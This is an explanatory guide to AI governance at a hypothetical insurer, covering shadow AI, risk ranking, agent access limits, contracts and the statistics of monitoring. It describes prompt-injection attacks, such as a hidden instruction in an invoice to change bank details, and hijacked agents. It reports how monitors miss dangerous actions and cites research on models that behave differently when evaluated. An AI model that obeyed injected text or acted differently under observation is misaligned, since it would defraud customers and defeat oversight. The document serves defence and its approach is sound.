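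People forget to update spreadsheets, so it helps to give AI systems access only if they are listed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key not listed in it. If the insurer adopted this rule, a team would have to register a new agent before connecting it to the customer database. The rule would not stop a handler from using a chatbot in a browser, because the handler enters the data by hand and the chatbot needs no access to the insurer's systems.

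### Shadow AI

A claims handler who pastes a forty-page medical report into a free chatbot is using shadow AI, meaning AI tools that the organisation has not approved. The handler is usually trying to finish work on time, but the insurer has no contract with the chatbot's provider and cannot tell how long the provider will keep the report or who will see it.

In recent surveys, the share of staff who use AI without their employer's approval or oversight ranges from a fifth to well over half. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in twelve countries in December 2025 and January 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers (HCAMag, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). Between one-fifth and one-third of them used AI outside the IT department's governance (Help Net Security, *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*). A Cybernews survey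 of more than 1,000 US employees found that 59% used tools their companies had not formally approved. Among the executives and senior managers in that survey, the figure was 93% (Journal of Accountancy, *Lurking in the shadows*).

The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. A tool can lack formal approval even though the IT department knows about it and tolerates it, so Cybernews's definition could include people whom Lenovo's would leave out. IDC (2025) asked a different question from either. In its April 2025 survey, 39% of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work, 17% used tools they paid for privately and only 23% used tools their employer provided, but the free tools were not necessarily forbidden. All these figures are self-reported by employees, and Lenovo sells equipment and services to the companies it surveys.

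For an insurer with 2,000 staff, the range is equivalent to between 400 and nearly 1,200 people using shadow AI. Even 400 is too many to dismiss as a few careless individuals. The insurer can ban unapproved tools, provide an approved alternative or block access technically.

A ban is inexpensive and makes the rule clear, but it works only on people who choose to obey it. In a survey of 2,000 UK and US employees by the security company BlackFog, reported in TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026), 60% were willing to accept the security risks of unsanctioned tools to work faster or meet deadlines. If Cybernews's figure for senior managers is roughly right, many of the people who write the bans also break them. A ban also gives people a reason to hide what they do, which makes staff declarations less reliable.

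Providing an approved AI tool reduces the motive to use unapproved ones. BlackFog also found that 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed, although this does not show that they would switch if given one. The approved tool must also do what employees need. The Journal of Accountancy reports that approved tools commonly fall short, and a handler whose approved tool cannot read a scanned report will go back to the free one.

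A technical block can stop an upload even if the handler wants to make it. The insurer might block unapproved AI sites on its laptops, or stop anyone from pasting bank details into a web form. But a handler can still photograph the report with a personal phone, which the company doesn't control, and blocking a chatbot's website won't prevent use of the same model inside an approved word processor.

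APRA found that many of the firms it reviewed relied on written policy or on detecting misuse afterwards, and lacked preventative controls. But it commended efforts to encourage staff to experiment with AI. It makes sense for the insurer to provide a useful approved tool first, then block the uploads that could do most harm. If it blocks uploads first, some of the activity will move to phones, where the insurer can't see it. None of these surveys compared the three measures with each other, so the insurer should count visits to unapproved sites before and after each change.

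### Ranking the systems

The insurer cannot examine a newsletter tool as closely as a payment agent, and has no reason to. It needs to give each system a rank that determines who approves the system, what it may reach and how often somebody reviews it. Four factors are enough for a workable ranking.

The assessor first lists everything the system's account can read, change or send, including things the system never needs (*access*). The assessor then estimates the worst plausible result if the system made a serious mistake, or if an attacker controlled it, with all of that access (*harm*). This estimate gives a starting rank of low, medium or high. The rank rises by one step if the company could not undo most of the harm (*reversibility*), and by another if the system acts before a person has checked its work (*autonomy*), up to a maximum of high.

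The newsletter tool starts low and stays there, because an editor reads the draft and can correct a mistake in the next issue. The claims assistant starts at medium because a bad score could lead a handler to underpay a claim, but the handler makes the decision and the insurer can reopen the case. At 10,000 claims a week, even a small bias affects many people, so a cautious risk officer could reasonably rank the assistant high. If the insurer let it settle small claims without a handler, that autonomy alone would raise it to high. The payment agent starts high because it reads customer files and bank details, and no one can undo a leak.

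Scoring each factor out of five and adding up the points would allow good scores to hide a bad one. For example, an agent that books meeting rooms does little harm in normal use, but if the IT department gave it an administrator's account, an attacker who took it over could do nearly anything.

Each rank then triggers a set of requirements, which might look like this at the insurer.

| Rank | Who approves it | What it may reach | When to review it |
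|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The department's manager | No customer data; cannot act in other systems | Once a year |
| Medium | The accountable executive, with the risk team's advice | Only the data its task needs, without power to change it | Every six months, and when the model changes |
| High | The accountable executive, with a separate written opinion from the risk officer | Its own account, fixed limits, and a person's approval for steps that are hard to undo | Every three months, and before any change |

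Refusal should be a fourth outcome. The National AI Centre's *AI screening tool* (2025) separates uses that need higher approval or extra attention from those that pose unacceptable risk. An agent that both prepared and approved payments of any size would pose unacceptable risk.

MAS's consultation draft used slightly different factors, which Waystone lists as impact, complexity and reliance. Complexity includes how opaque the model is, and reliance includes whether the firm uses it for critical decisions. An insurer under MAS's supervision would need to add both. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the proposals called for an assessment of each use of AI, so one language model with two uses could have two ranks.

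The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a plain reading, this rules out the insurer's payment agent. The same guidance describes approval steps for agents that take high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise. An insurer that does so should record why, and start with small refunds to accounts already on file. The agent can take on changes of bank details later, once there is a record of its work that somebody can examine.

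### Limiting what an agent can reach

Access limits matter so much for AI agents because nobody knows how to stop prompt injection reliably. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that ordinary software can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. It therefore has no built-in way to tell its owner's instructions from a line hidden in a repair invoice.

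Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give less weight to instructions inside documents and by marking which text comes from outside. Filters that look for known phrases are weaker, since an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should assume an attacker can direct the model to use any tool it has. The damage an attack can do then depends on what those tools allow.

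He recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between two developers. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An unknown garage has no right to change a policyholder's bank details, so the part of the agent that reads the garage's invoice shouldn't either. The insurer could have one component read the invoice and extract the amount, date and claim number, with no access to anything else. A second component would prepare the refund from those three items without seeing the invoice. A false amount could still get through, but a hidden command to change bank details would reach only the first component, which has no access to them.

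The agent also needs its own identity. A shared login hides who did what. APRA found that firms had not yet adjusted their identity and access management to non-human users such as AI agents. The insurer should give the agent an account that no employee shares and that the security team can revoke without locking anyone else out. In a draft concept paper from NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) also propose linking an agent's account to the user it acts for. If a handler asks the agent to prepare a refund, the log should record both the agent and the handler.

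#### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. The insurer's agent needs to read the file for the request it is handling and add a proposal to the queue. It doesn't need to approve payments, send email, change its own permissions or edit the logs of its actions.

The agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with too much access. For convenience, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account carried out every action. Security specialists call such an agent a *confused deputy* because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

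Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, whose steps are known in advance. One of Booth and colleagues' open questions is how to set the minimum access when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In the meantime, the insurer can start with too little access and add to it. When the agent fails to complete a task because it cannot open a record, Stead can decide whether the task justifies the access. This will annoy the claims department for a few weeks, and starting with broad access would be more comfortable. But broad access tends not to be trimmed later, because no one complains about access they don't use.

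#### Credentials that expire

An agent uses a credential, such as a password or digital key, to prove to other systems that it is allowed in. If the credential never expires, someone who steals it can use it for months. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, they recommend separate credentials issued only when needed. They also advise checking permission at every request. An agent that checks only at start-up may keep acting on a permission after it has been withdrawn.

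At the insurer, each request could generate a credential that opens one customer's file and expires after ten minutes. If the agent tried to open unrelated files at two in the morning, as in the earlier example, the customer database would block the first attempt and alert the duty manager, who could investigate before any files leaked.

#### Limits on money and actions

The insurer's agent proposes about 600 refunds a day, averaging €80 each, or €48,000 in total. A daily limit of €60,000 leaves room for a busy day. If an attacker gained control of the agent and tired approvers accepted everything it proposed, the insurer could lose up to €60,000 that day before the payment system blocked further refunds. Without the limit, the loss would depend on how quickly somebody noticed the attack.

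A limit on actions works the same way. The agent handles about 125 requests an hour during the working day, so a limit of 200 customer files an hour should rarely interfere with normal work. The limit would greatly slow an attempt to copy the whole customer database.

The payment system and the database must enforce these limits. Instructing the agent never to exceed €60,000 achieves little, because a prompt injection attack works by replacing the agent's instructions. David C similarly advises designers to rely on safeguards that don't involve a language model.

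#### Approval for steps that are hard to undo

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person to approve any high-impact action before it happens, so that mistakes can be caught before they grow. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could instruct it to classify a fraudulent payment as routine.

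The insurer can fairly easily correct a refund to the card a customer originally used. Changing bank details is much riskier, because the next claim payment may go to a fraudster who empties the account within the hour. The insurer could therefore let one approver accept a small refund, but require a second person to phone the customer before any change of bank details. That person must use the number already on file, because the fraudster may have supplied the one in the letter.

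This check would block the hidden line in the repair invoice even if every earlier defence failed. But approval protects the insurer only if the approver actually checks, and none of these limits prevents frauds small enough to stay within them. An attacker who learned about the €500 threshold could submit a series of invoices for €450. The daily limit would cap the loss but would not detect the false invoices.

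### The evidence from breached companies

The most widely quoted figures on AI access controls come from IBM's annual study of data breaches. For the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, studied 602 organisations worldwide that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sponsored the research and analysed the results. More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of these organisations lacked proper AI access controls. ComplexDiscovery gives the exact share with AI breaches as 21% and identifies the controls as role-based access, which ties each user's permissions to their job, and multifactor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity.

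The study can't show whether the missing controls caused the breaches, because every organisation in it had suffered a breach of some kind. It therefore has no figure for how many companies without a breach also lacked the controls. If that figure were 92%, the same as among the breached companies, then companies with and without the controls would suffer breaches at the same rate, and the controls would appear to make no difference. If it were only 30%, the controls would look very valuable.

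As a partial comparison, IBM reports that only 40% of all the organisations said they used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 116 of the 126 organisations with an AI breach lacked controls, compared with roughly 245 of the other 476, or about half. This large difference is consistent with the controls helping.

The 92% figure falls short of proving that poor access controls cause AI breaches. The comparison is between companies breached through their AI and companies breached by another route, so it leaves out any company whose controls kept every attacker out. "Proper" controls may also be a stricter standard than having some controls, and a company that has just suffered an AI breach is likely to judge its own controls harshly. Companies with poor access controls may also be careless in other ways that let attackers in. ComplexDiscovery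 points out that the organisations reported on themselves and were not a random sample. IBM sells identity and security products, so it benefits if readers conclude that poor controls cause these breaches.

The year before, IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had AI breaches, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls. Each edition draws a different sample, so the increase from 13% to 21% does not show that the same companies became less secure. ComplexDiscovery reports that the share of organisations reporting a security incident involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%, while only 29% regularly audited for unapproved tools. The same caution applies to this increase, and some of it could come from companies getting better at noticing such incidents.

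The causes are more useful to the insurer than the 92% figure. The two most common, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromises of connections, applications or plug-ins. Both are in the systems around the model, which the security team already knows how to secure. The case for access limits doesn't depend on IBM's figures, because an agent whose account cannot send money will not send it, even if it reads instructions to do so in an invoice.

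### What supplier contracts leave out

The insurer can set limits on its own systems, but its supplier controls the model. APRA found that contracts often lagged behind how firms used AI. It saw little evidence of specific terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes to data handling. The lack of any of these terms could cause problems for the payment agent.

Without audit rights, the insurer has to accept the supplier's account of how well the agent works and how securely the supplier runs it. A large supplier may refuse to let a mid-sized customer inspect its systems. The insurer could then ask for a recent report by an independent auditor and the right to run its own tests on the agent, on condition that it keeps the results private. If the supplier refuses that too, the risk officer should record this in their opinion.

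Customers can easily overlook model updates because they may not have to do anything to receive them. Suppose the supplier installs a new model overnight, and the agent becomes slightly worse at reading handwritten account numbers. The insurer has tested only the old model. A useful contract would require the supplier to give thirty days' notice and a copy of the new version to test, and would let the insurer stay on the old version for a while if the tests go badly.

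The contract should require the supplier to report incidents beyond attacks on its own network. If another customer discovers that a certain kind of invoice can take control of the agent, the supplier should tell the insurer within a day or so, while the insurer can still block such invoices. The contract should also require the supplier to pass on warnings from the underlying model's developer, since the insurer has no contract with that company.

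The contract needs to specify where the supplier keeps customer files, how long it keeps them and whether it may use them to train models. It should forbid changes to these terms without the insurer's agreement. Otherwise, the supplier can announce a change in a routine email that makes a lawful use of medical records unlawful, and the insurer may not find out until a customer complains.

Contracts do less to solve the problem of concentration. APRA found some firms heavily dependent on one provider for several uses of AI. Firms cannot always see this dependence, because AI inside ordinary software may rely on models and subcontractors they don't know about. The insurer might buy its claims assistant and its payment agent from different vendors, then discover from the inventory's supplier row that both use the same language model. An outage or a bad update at that model's developer would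 affect both systems at once. APRA expects firms to map these dependencies, including their suppliers' suppliers.

Few of the firms APRA reviewed had robust contingency plans or had tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. An exit clause gives the insurer the right to leave, but a test may show that it can't do so in practice. The insurer could export a month of the agent's records and try to load them into a rival product, or have staff do the agent's work by hand for a day. It might find that only the current supplier can read the records' format. Learning this before signing a renewal is better than learning it on the day the service stops, because the supplier still has a reason to fix the problem.

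## Monitoring AI systems in operation

Access limits cap how much the insurer can lose through its payment agent, but they would not reveal a series of false €450 invoices or a claims assistant that had begun to score badly. To catch either problem, the insurer has to measure both systems while they run, decide in advance which results are cause for concern, and make sure somebody acts on them.

Methods for monitoring AI systems in operation are less settled than one might expect. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues combined the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers and published the result in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Participants complained that they had no standards to follow, and one said it was "often unclear what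 exactly to monitor and how". NIST AI 800-4 describes the problems usefully but does not test any solutions, and its literature review stops at June 2025, before most of the evidence on using AI models as monitors was published.

### What to measure

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. Here is one measure for each at the insurer.

| Category | Question | One measure at the insurer |
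|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled claims that the claims assistant scores wrongly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Minutes each week when the payment agent is unavailable |
| Human factors | Can people understand the system and use it well? | How often handlers depart from the claims score |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts by the agent to open a file with no open request |
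| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Share of bank-detail changes with a recorded call to the customer |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to people more widely? | Difference between customer groups in successful appeals |

Some of these are much easier to collect than others. The insurer's software already records outages, so a technical team working alone will probably chart outages in detail and report nothing on appeals. Workshop participants called this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

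Some measures are also ambiguous. If handlers depart from the assistant's score in only 1% of claims, the assistant may be very good, or the handlers may have stopped thinking about the scores. The insurer can tell which only by checking whether the accepted scores were right.

### What makes monitoring difficult

The most basic obstacle is the lack of ground truth, a reliable record of the right answers. To know that a score of 80 was wrong, the insurer needs to know what score the claim deserved. It may learn this months later, when a customer appeals, or never. The insurer can create some ground truth by asking experienced handlers to assess a sample of claims themselves. They should do so before seeing the assistant's scores, because people who have just seen a score tend to find reasons to justify it.

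Drift is difficult partly because either the claims or the system can change. After a bad winter, water damage might account for 30% of claims instead of 10%. The insurer can detect this immediately by comparing incoming claims with those in its test set, even if it doesn't know whether any scores are wrong. The scores may be no worse, but the old error rate came from a different mix of claims, so the insurer should check more water-damage claims until it has a new rate. The system can also change while the claims stay the same, for example when the supplier replaces the model. A jump in the average score for ordinary claims can be an early sign of this.

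Logs of an AI agent's actions are often scattered across several systems. The agent's supplier records what the model wrote, the cloud host records the agent's connections, the customer database records which files the agent opened, and the payment system records who approved the change. If these records share no reference number and the systems' clocks differ by a few minutes, reconstructing the history of a single refund could take an afternoon.

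Workshop participants said that cost discourages organisations from solving these problems, and long agent tasks are especially expensive to examine. The insurer can save money by using the ranks in its AI inventory to decide how closely to monitor each system, checking the payment agent daily and the newsletter tool hardly at all.

The last obstacle, unusual in ordinary software, is that a model may behave differently in use than under evaluation. Rao and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists methods for detecting deceptive behaviour as underexplored. In the meantime, monitors should rely more on what an agent did than on its explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that reads the user's requests and the agent's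 actions but none of the agent's commentary, so that commentary cannot lead it to approve a dangerous action.

### Setting up the monitoring

The insurer should first measure a baseline error rate while the system is working acceptably. If handlers reassess 2,000 claims and find 40 wrong scores, the baseline is 2%, although with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 2.7%. Staff should compare each later week's error rate with the baseline rather than with the previous week's. If the rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point every week, no weekly change would look alarming, but the rate would double in twenty weeks.

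The log should include the input, output, approval and tool calls for every request. A tool call is an instruction the agent sends to another program. For a refund, the log would hold the garage's invoice, the agent's proposal, the files the agent opened or tried to open, and the approver's name and the time of the decision. Each entry also needs a reference number that all the systems share, and the model's version, without which nobody can tell whether a run of errors began with an update. The law sets a minimum period for keeping logs of some high-risk systems, but the insurer may need to keep certain records longer because a customer can dispute a claim a year after the payment.

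The risk team should set thresholds before it sees the results, because anyone who sets one after a bad week will be tempted to put it just above that week's figure. It helps to have one level that starts an investigation and a higher one that stops the system. For example, the insurer might check another 200 claims the same week if it finds eight wrong scores in a sample of 200, and might pause the agent after a single confirmed payment to a fraudster.

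An alert is useful only if it reaches someone responsible for responding. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand and an AI model that reviews its conversations. The reviewing model noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 test conversations. None of these notes raised an alarm, because the alarm responded only to technical failures and a few fixed checks. The reviewing model also had no suitable category for many of the faults. Of its 114 notes about order confirmations or cart contents, 113 were filed under "brand voice".

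At the insurer, alerts about the payment agent should go to Karen Stead by day and the duty operations manager at night, with a copy to the risk team. Each alert should include the first thing to do and how soon to do it. Once a quarter, the security team could send a harmless test alert and time the response to check whether anyone reads the alerts.

#### Re-testing after an update

Every model update needs a new test, because the baseline was measured on the old model. The insurer can keep a fixed set of past claims with agreed answers, including some that went wrong before, and run the new version on them several times, because its outputs may vary. If the supplier gives notice of the update, the insurer can do this before the switch. Afterwards, it should check more live claims than usual for a few weeks. It shouldn't simply adopt the new error rate as its baseline, or it could come to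 accept a series of small deteriorations as normal.

An update to the monitor can be just as disruptive. MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools and uses AI models to check their answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy check, the share of answers passing it fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The answers had not got worse, but the team spent considerable time establishing that. If the insurer uses an AI monitor, it should record the monitor's version too, and avoid updating the monitor and the monitored system in the same week.

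### How many claims to check

The claims assistant scores 10,000 claims a week, and handlers can reassess only a few hundred. Suppose its normal error rate is 2%, and the insurer regards 4% as unacceptable. In a random sample of 200 claims, the insurer would expect about four errors in a normal week and about eight if the rate has doubled. The actual counts will vary by chance, so any threshold will sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a real problem.

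The binomial distribution shows how often. If each of *n* claims has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability of finding exactly *k* errors is:

n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

With 200 claims and an error rate of 2%, the chance of finding seven or fewer errors is 95.1%. An alert set at eight or more errors will therefore go off in 4.9% of normal weeks. Repeating the calculation with an error rate of 4% gives the chance that the alert will go off if the error rate doubles. The table compares three plans.

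| Claims checked each week | Errors that trigger an alert | False alarm in a normal week | Chance of catching a doubling in a given week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 or more | 11% | 69% |
| 200 | 8 or more | 5% | 55% |
| 400 | 13 or more | 6% | 81% |

The insurer's weekly check has a 55% chance of noticing that the error rate has doubled, so the chance of at least one alert is about 80% within two weeks and 96% within four. Whether that is quick enough depends on how much harm the delay does. At 10,000 claims a week, an error rate of 4% instead of 2% adds about 200 wrong scores each week.

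Lowering the threshold to seven catches a doubling sooner, but raises false alarms from two or three a year to nearly six. Checking 400 claims a week improves detection with almost no increase in false alarms, but doubles the checkers' work. The insurer could also check 200 claims a week and judge them in fortnightly batches of 400. It would then have an 81% chance of catching a doubling that lasted the whole fortnight, and fewer false alarms over the year, but it would always have to wait two weeks for each result.

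These calculations are somewhat optimistic. Errors often arrive together, as when one flooded town produces thirty bad scores, and the chances of a false alarm and a missed problem then differ from those in the table. Checkers also miss errors. If they overlook one wrong score in five, a true error rate of 4% looks like 3.2%, and the chance of an alert in a given week falls from 55% to about 31%. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One found fifteen defects and the other nine, with only eight in common, and nearly all the disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. If two handlers checked part of each sample, the insurer would see how much its checkers overlook.

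Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, the chance of at least one in a year is about 93%, so a single alert is weak evidence of trouble. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a running range for the error rate that remains valid however often somebody checks it. The range is wider than an ordinary margin of error for the same data because it has to allow for repeated checks.

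The same paper recommends random samples in which each item has a known, but not necessarily equal, probability of being selected. If 1,000 of the week's claims are large, the insurer could check 100 of them at random, and 100 of the remaining 9,000. Each error among the large claims would then count as ten in the weekly estimate, and each error among the small ones as 90. If handlers instead choose claims that look interesting, the probabilities are unknown and the errors cannot be weighted in this way.

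#### When the sample contains no failures

If there are no failures in 300 checks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 checks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of checks, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For the payment agent, a failure rate of 1% would mean ten wrong proposals a day. The insurer's board tolerates ten wrong payments a quarter, or about one in 6,300. To show by sampling alone that the rate was below this, the insurer would have to check about 18,900 completed changes without finding a failure, which is almost four weeks of the agent's entire output. For failures this rare, the insurer will learn more from customers' complaints and payments that banks return.

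### Rare failures and deliberate attacks

Random sampling is a poor way to find a particular fraud, though it works well for estimating how often a common error occurs. The payment agent proposes about 5,000 changes in a working week. If staff check 100 at random, a single fraudulent change has a 2% chance of being among them. Even with ten frauds in the week, the sample has only about an 18% chance of including one or more. Ten frauds would also raise the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, too little for anybody to notice in a sample of that size.

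An attacker can make things worse by keeping each fraud as ordinary as possible. For such cases, the insurer needs event-based detection, in which software examines every event as it happens and raises an alert when it matches a suspicious pattern. For the payment agent, useful patterns might include:

- The agent tries to open a customer's file without an open request, even if the database refuses.
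- The same new account number appears in proposals for unrelated customers.
- One repairer's invoices cluster just below the €500 limit for a refund with one approver.
- Somebody changes the agent's permissions or turns off part of its log.

The third pattern would catch the €450 invoices, which no individual approver has much reason to question.

Rules like these detect only what somebody thought to look for, and a rule that wrongly fires on 1% of the agent's changes would produce 50 false alerts a week. Random samples remain useful partly because a checker may find an odd case that no rule covers and then write a rule for it.

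### AI models as monitors

An AI model can read all 10,000 claims, as well as every conversation and tool call, at a fraction of what people would cost. Engineers call a model used this way an AI judge. The judge makes mistakes too, so the insurer needs to know how many problems it misses and how many of its alerts are false.

#### Missed problems

In one batch of conversations, Zhang and colleagues' automated alarm caught two of nine recurring problems that human reviewers had identified. In another, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects. Much of this failure came from how the alarm was connected to the reviewing model, which had often noted the problem. The system was also weakest on errors that only became visible across several messages, such as an agent losing track of which order the customer had confirmed. The insurer's agent could fail in a similar way. For example, a customer might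 send new bank details on Monday and withdraw them on Tuesday, but the agent might still prepare the change on Wednesday. A reviewing model that read only Wednesday's proposal would miss the error.

Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company called Lumivate, studied one agent in simulated conversations that favoured difficult cases, so their percentages may not apply elsewhere. Other research gives some support for the direction of the errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small AI models as judges of answers to reasoning and mathematics questions. Roughly 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best judges were cases where they accepted a wrong answer. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while the fourth, ChatGPT, did the reverse. An insurer therefore can't assume that every judge is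 lenient and adjust for it.

Questions of judgement may be especially hard. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that an AI model's marks for written judgments in a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from those of human examiners. Deciding whether a policy exclusion applies to a claim is more like that exam than like checking a sum.

#### False alarms

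MagicSchool had the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Over six months, its AI judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined those failures and confirmed only 6% of them. The second model may have been wrong about some, but a separate audit on test cases found only 24 real failures among 4,002 flags.

Rohlfs and colleagues improved this by choosing a model for each kind of check and rewriting the instructions so that only clear failures counted. They also often ran the same judge several times, and a flag reached the main queue only if every run agreed. On the same test cases, the new arrangement produced 88 flags, of which 43 were real. To check that the judges had not become lenient, the team tested them on 570 invented cases of severe failure, and they caught all of them. However, some of the 21 checks had very few such cases, and even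 if a judge caught twelve out of twelve, its true catch rate could be as low as about 74%. The team also tuned the judges on the test cases it used to measure them, so they could perform worse on new material.

Requiring every run to agree suits MagicSchool because its judges help staff improve products and do not block anything in real time. For the insurer's payment agent, a missed fraud does much more harm than a short delay, so it might be better to hold a change if any run flags it.

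Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding a slower second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both checks could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

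A different test set can give a very different figure. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test based on routine technical tasks, with some instructions more specific than others. The monitor missed 81% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked about 20% of the safe ones. This is a second-hand account, and another Anthropic model did much of the labelling, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Part of the gap arose because Anthropic designed Claude Code to let certain actions, such as edits to files within a project, bypass the monitor. An insurer buying a monitor should ask which of the agent's actions the monitor checks.

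#### Compared with people

These error rates are less worrying when compared with those of people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent and, partway through, each saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The monitor caught 800 commands that the testers let through and missed only six that they refused, so using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

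Anthropic sells the product and benefits from the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. People who check a small sample slowly, with the right documents in front of them, should do better than people clicking through requests in the middle of another task. Anthropic says the monitor does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment is still good evidence against assuming that a human check is better by default.

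Automated monitoring can cover more activity than any human team could read. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's automated monitor covered tens of millions of sessions of the company's internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and no conversation outside those tests triggered the highest level. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this is little evidence of how many subtler cases it missed, because employees could report only what they had noticed themselves.

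#### Why more judges help less than expected

Having several AI judges vote is less effective at reducing errors when the judges make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that correlation, the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared errors too.

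The loss can be greater within one family of models. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) estimates that a majority vote of three related judges, each wrong 15% of the time, would still be wrong 11.4% of the time, compared with about 6% for three independent judges of the same accuracy. The 11.4% figure assumes a correlation of 0.6, so it is only an illustration. For the insurer, this is a reason to choose a judge from a different developer than the claims assistant's model, and to expect only a modest benefit from adding a third or fourth judge.

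#### Using an imperfect monitor

A monitor can miss errors and flag correct outputs, so the number of flags can differ from the number of errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that many evaluation systems still treat a judge's output as ground truth. If the insurer's judge catches 80% of wrong scores and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones, then in a normal week, when 200 of the 10,000 scores are wrong, it flags 160 wrong scores and 196 correct ones. These 356 flags are 3.56% of all scores. Anyone who took this as the error rate would think the assistant was close to its 4% limit, when the true rate is 2%.

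Zhang and colleagues recommend a correction that comes from medical screening:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (3.56% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 2%. If the true rate doubled, the number of flags would rise from 356 to 512, so a mediocre judge can still detect a change. But the correction fails when a judge flags nothing, as happened with the coffee company's alarm, because nobody can tell from the flags alone whether the system is perfect or the monitor is broken.

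The insurer needs to measure the catch rate and false-alarm rate on its own claims. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* argues that a judge's error rates depend on the behaviour it reads, so they do not generally carry over from one agent to another. The argument is mathematical and the procedure still needs a trial on real agents, but it is a good reason not to rely on a supplier's advertised accuracy figure.

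The insurer could have the judge check every claim and handlers examine those it flags, while keeping the weekly random sample of all claims. If handlers looked only at flagged claims, they would never discover what the judge missed. But random sampling is a slow way to measure misses. In the example, the judge passes 9,644 claims, of which 40 are wrong, so a sample of 200 passed claims would contain about one error. Planting 50 claims with known wrong scores in a test copy of the system is faster, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

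### The privacy of customers and staff

Thorough monitoring creates a large new collection of sensitive data. The payment agent's log would contain bank details and invoices, and the claims assistant's would contain medical reports, all of which would be useful to an attacker. If the insurer uses an AI judge run by another company, it discloses these logs to a new supplier, so the judge needs its own entry in the AI inventory and contract terms on data.

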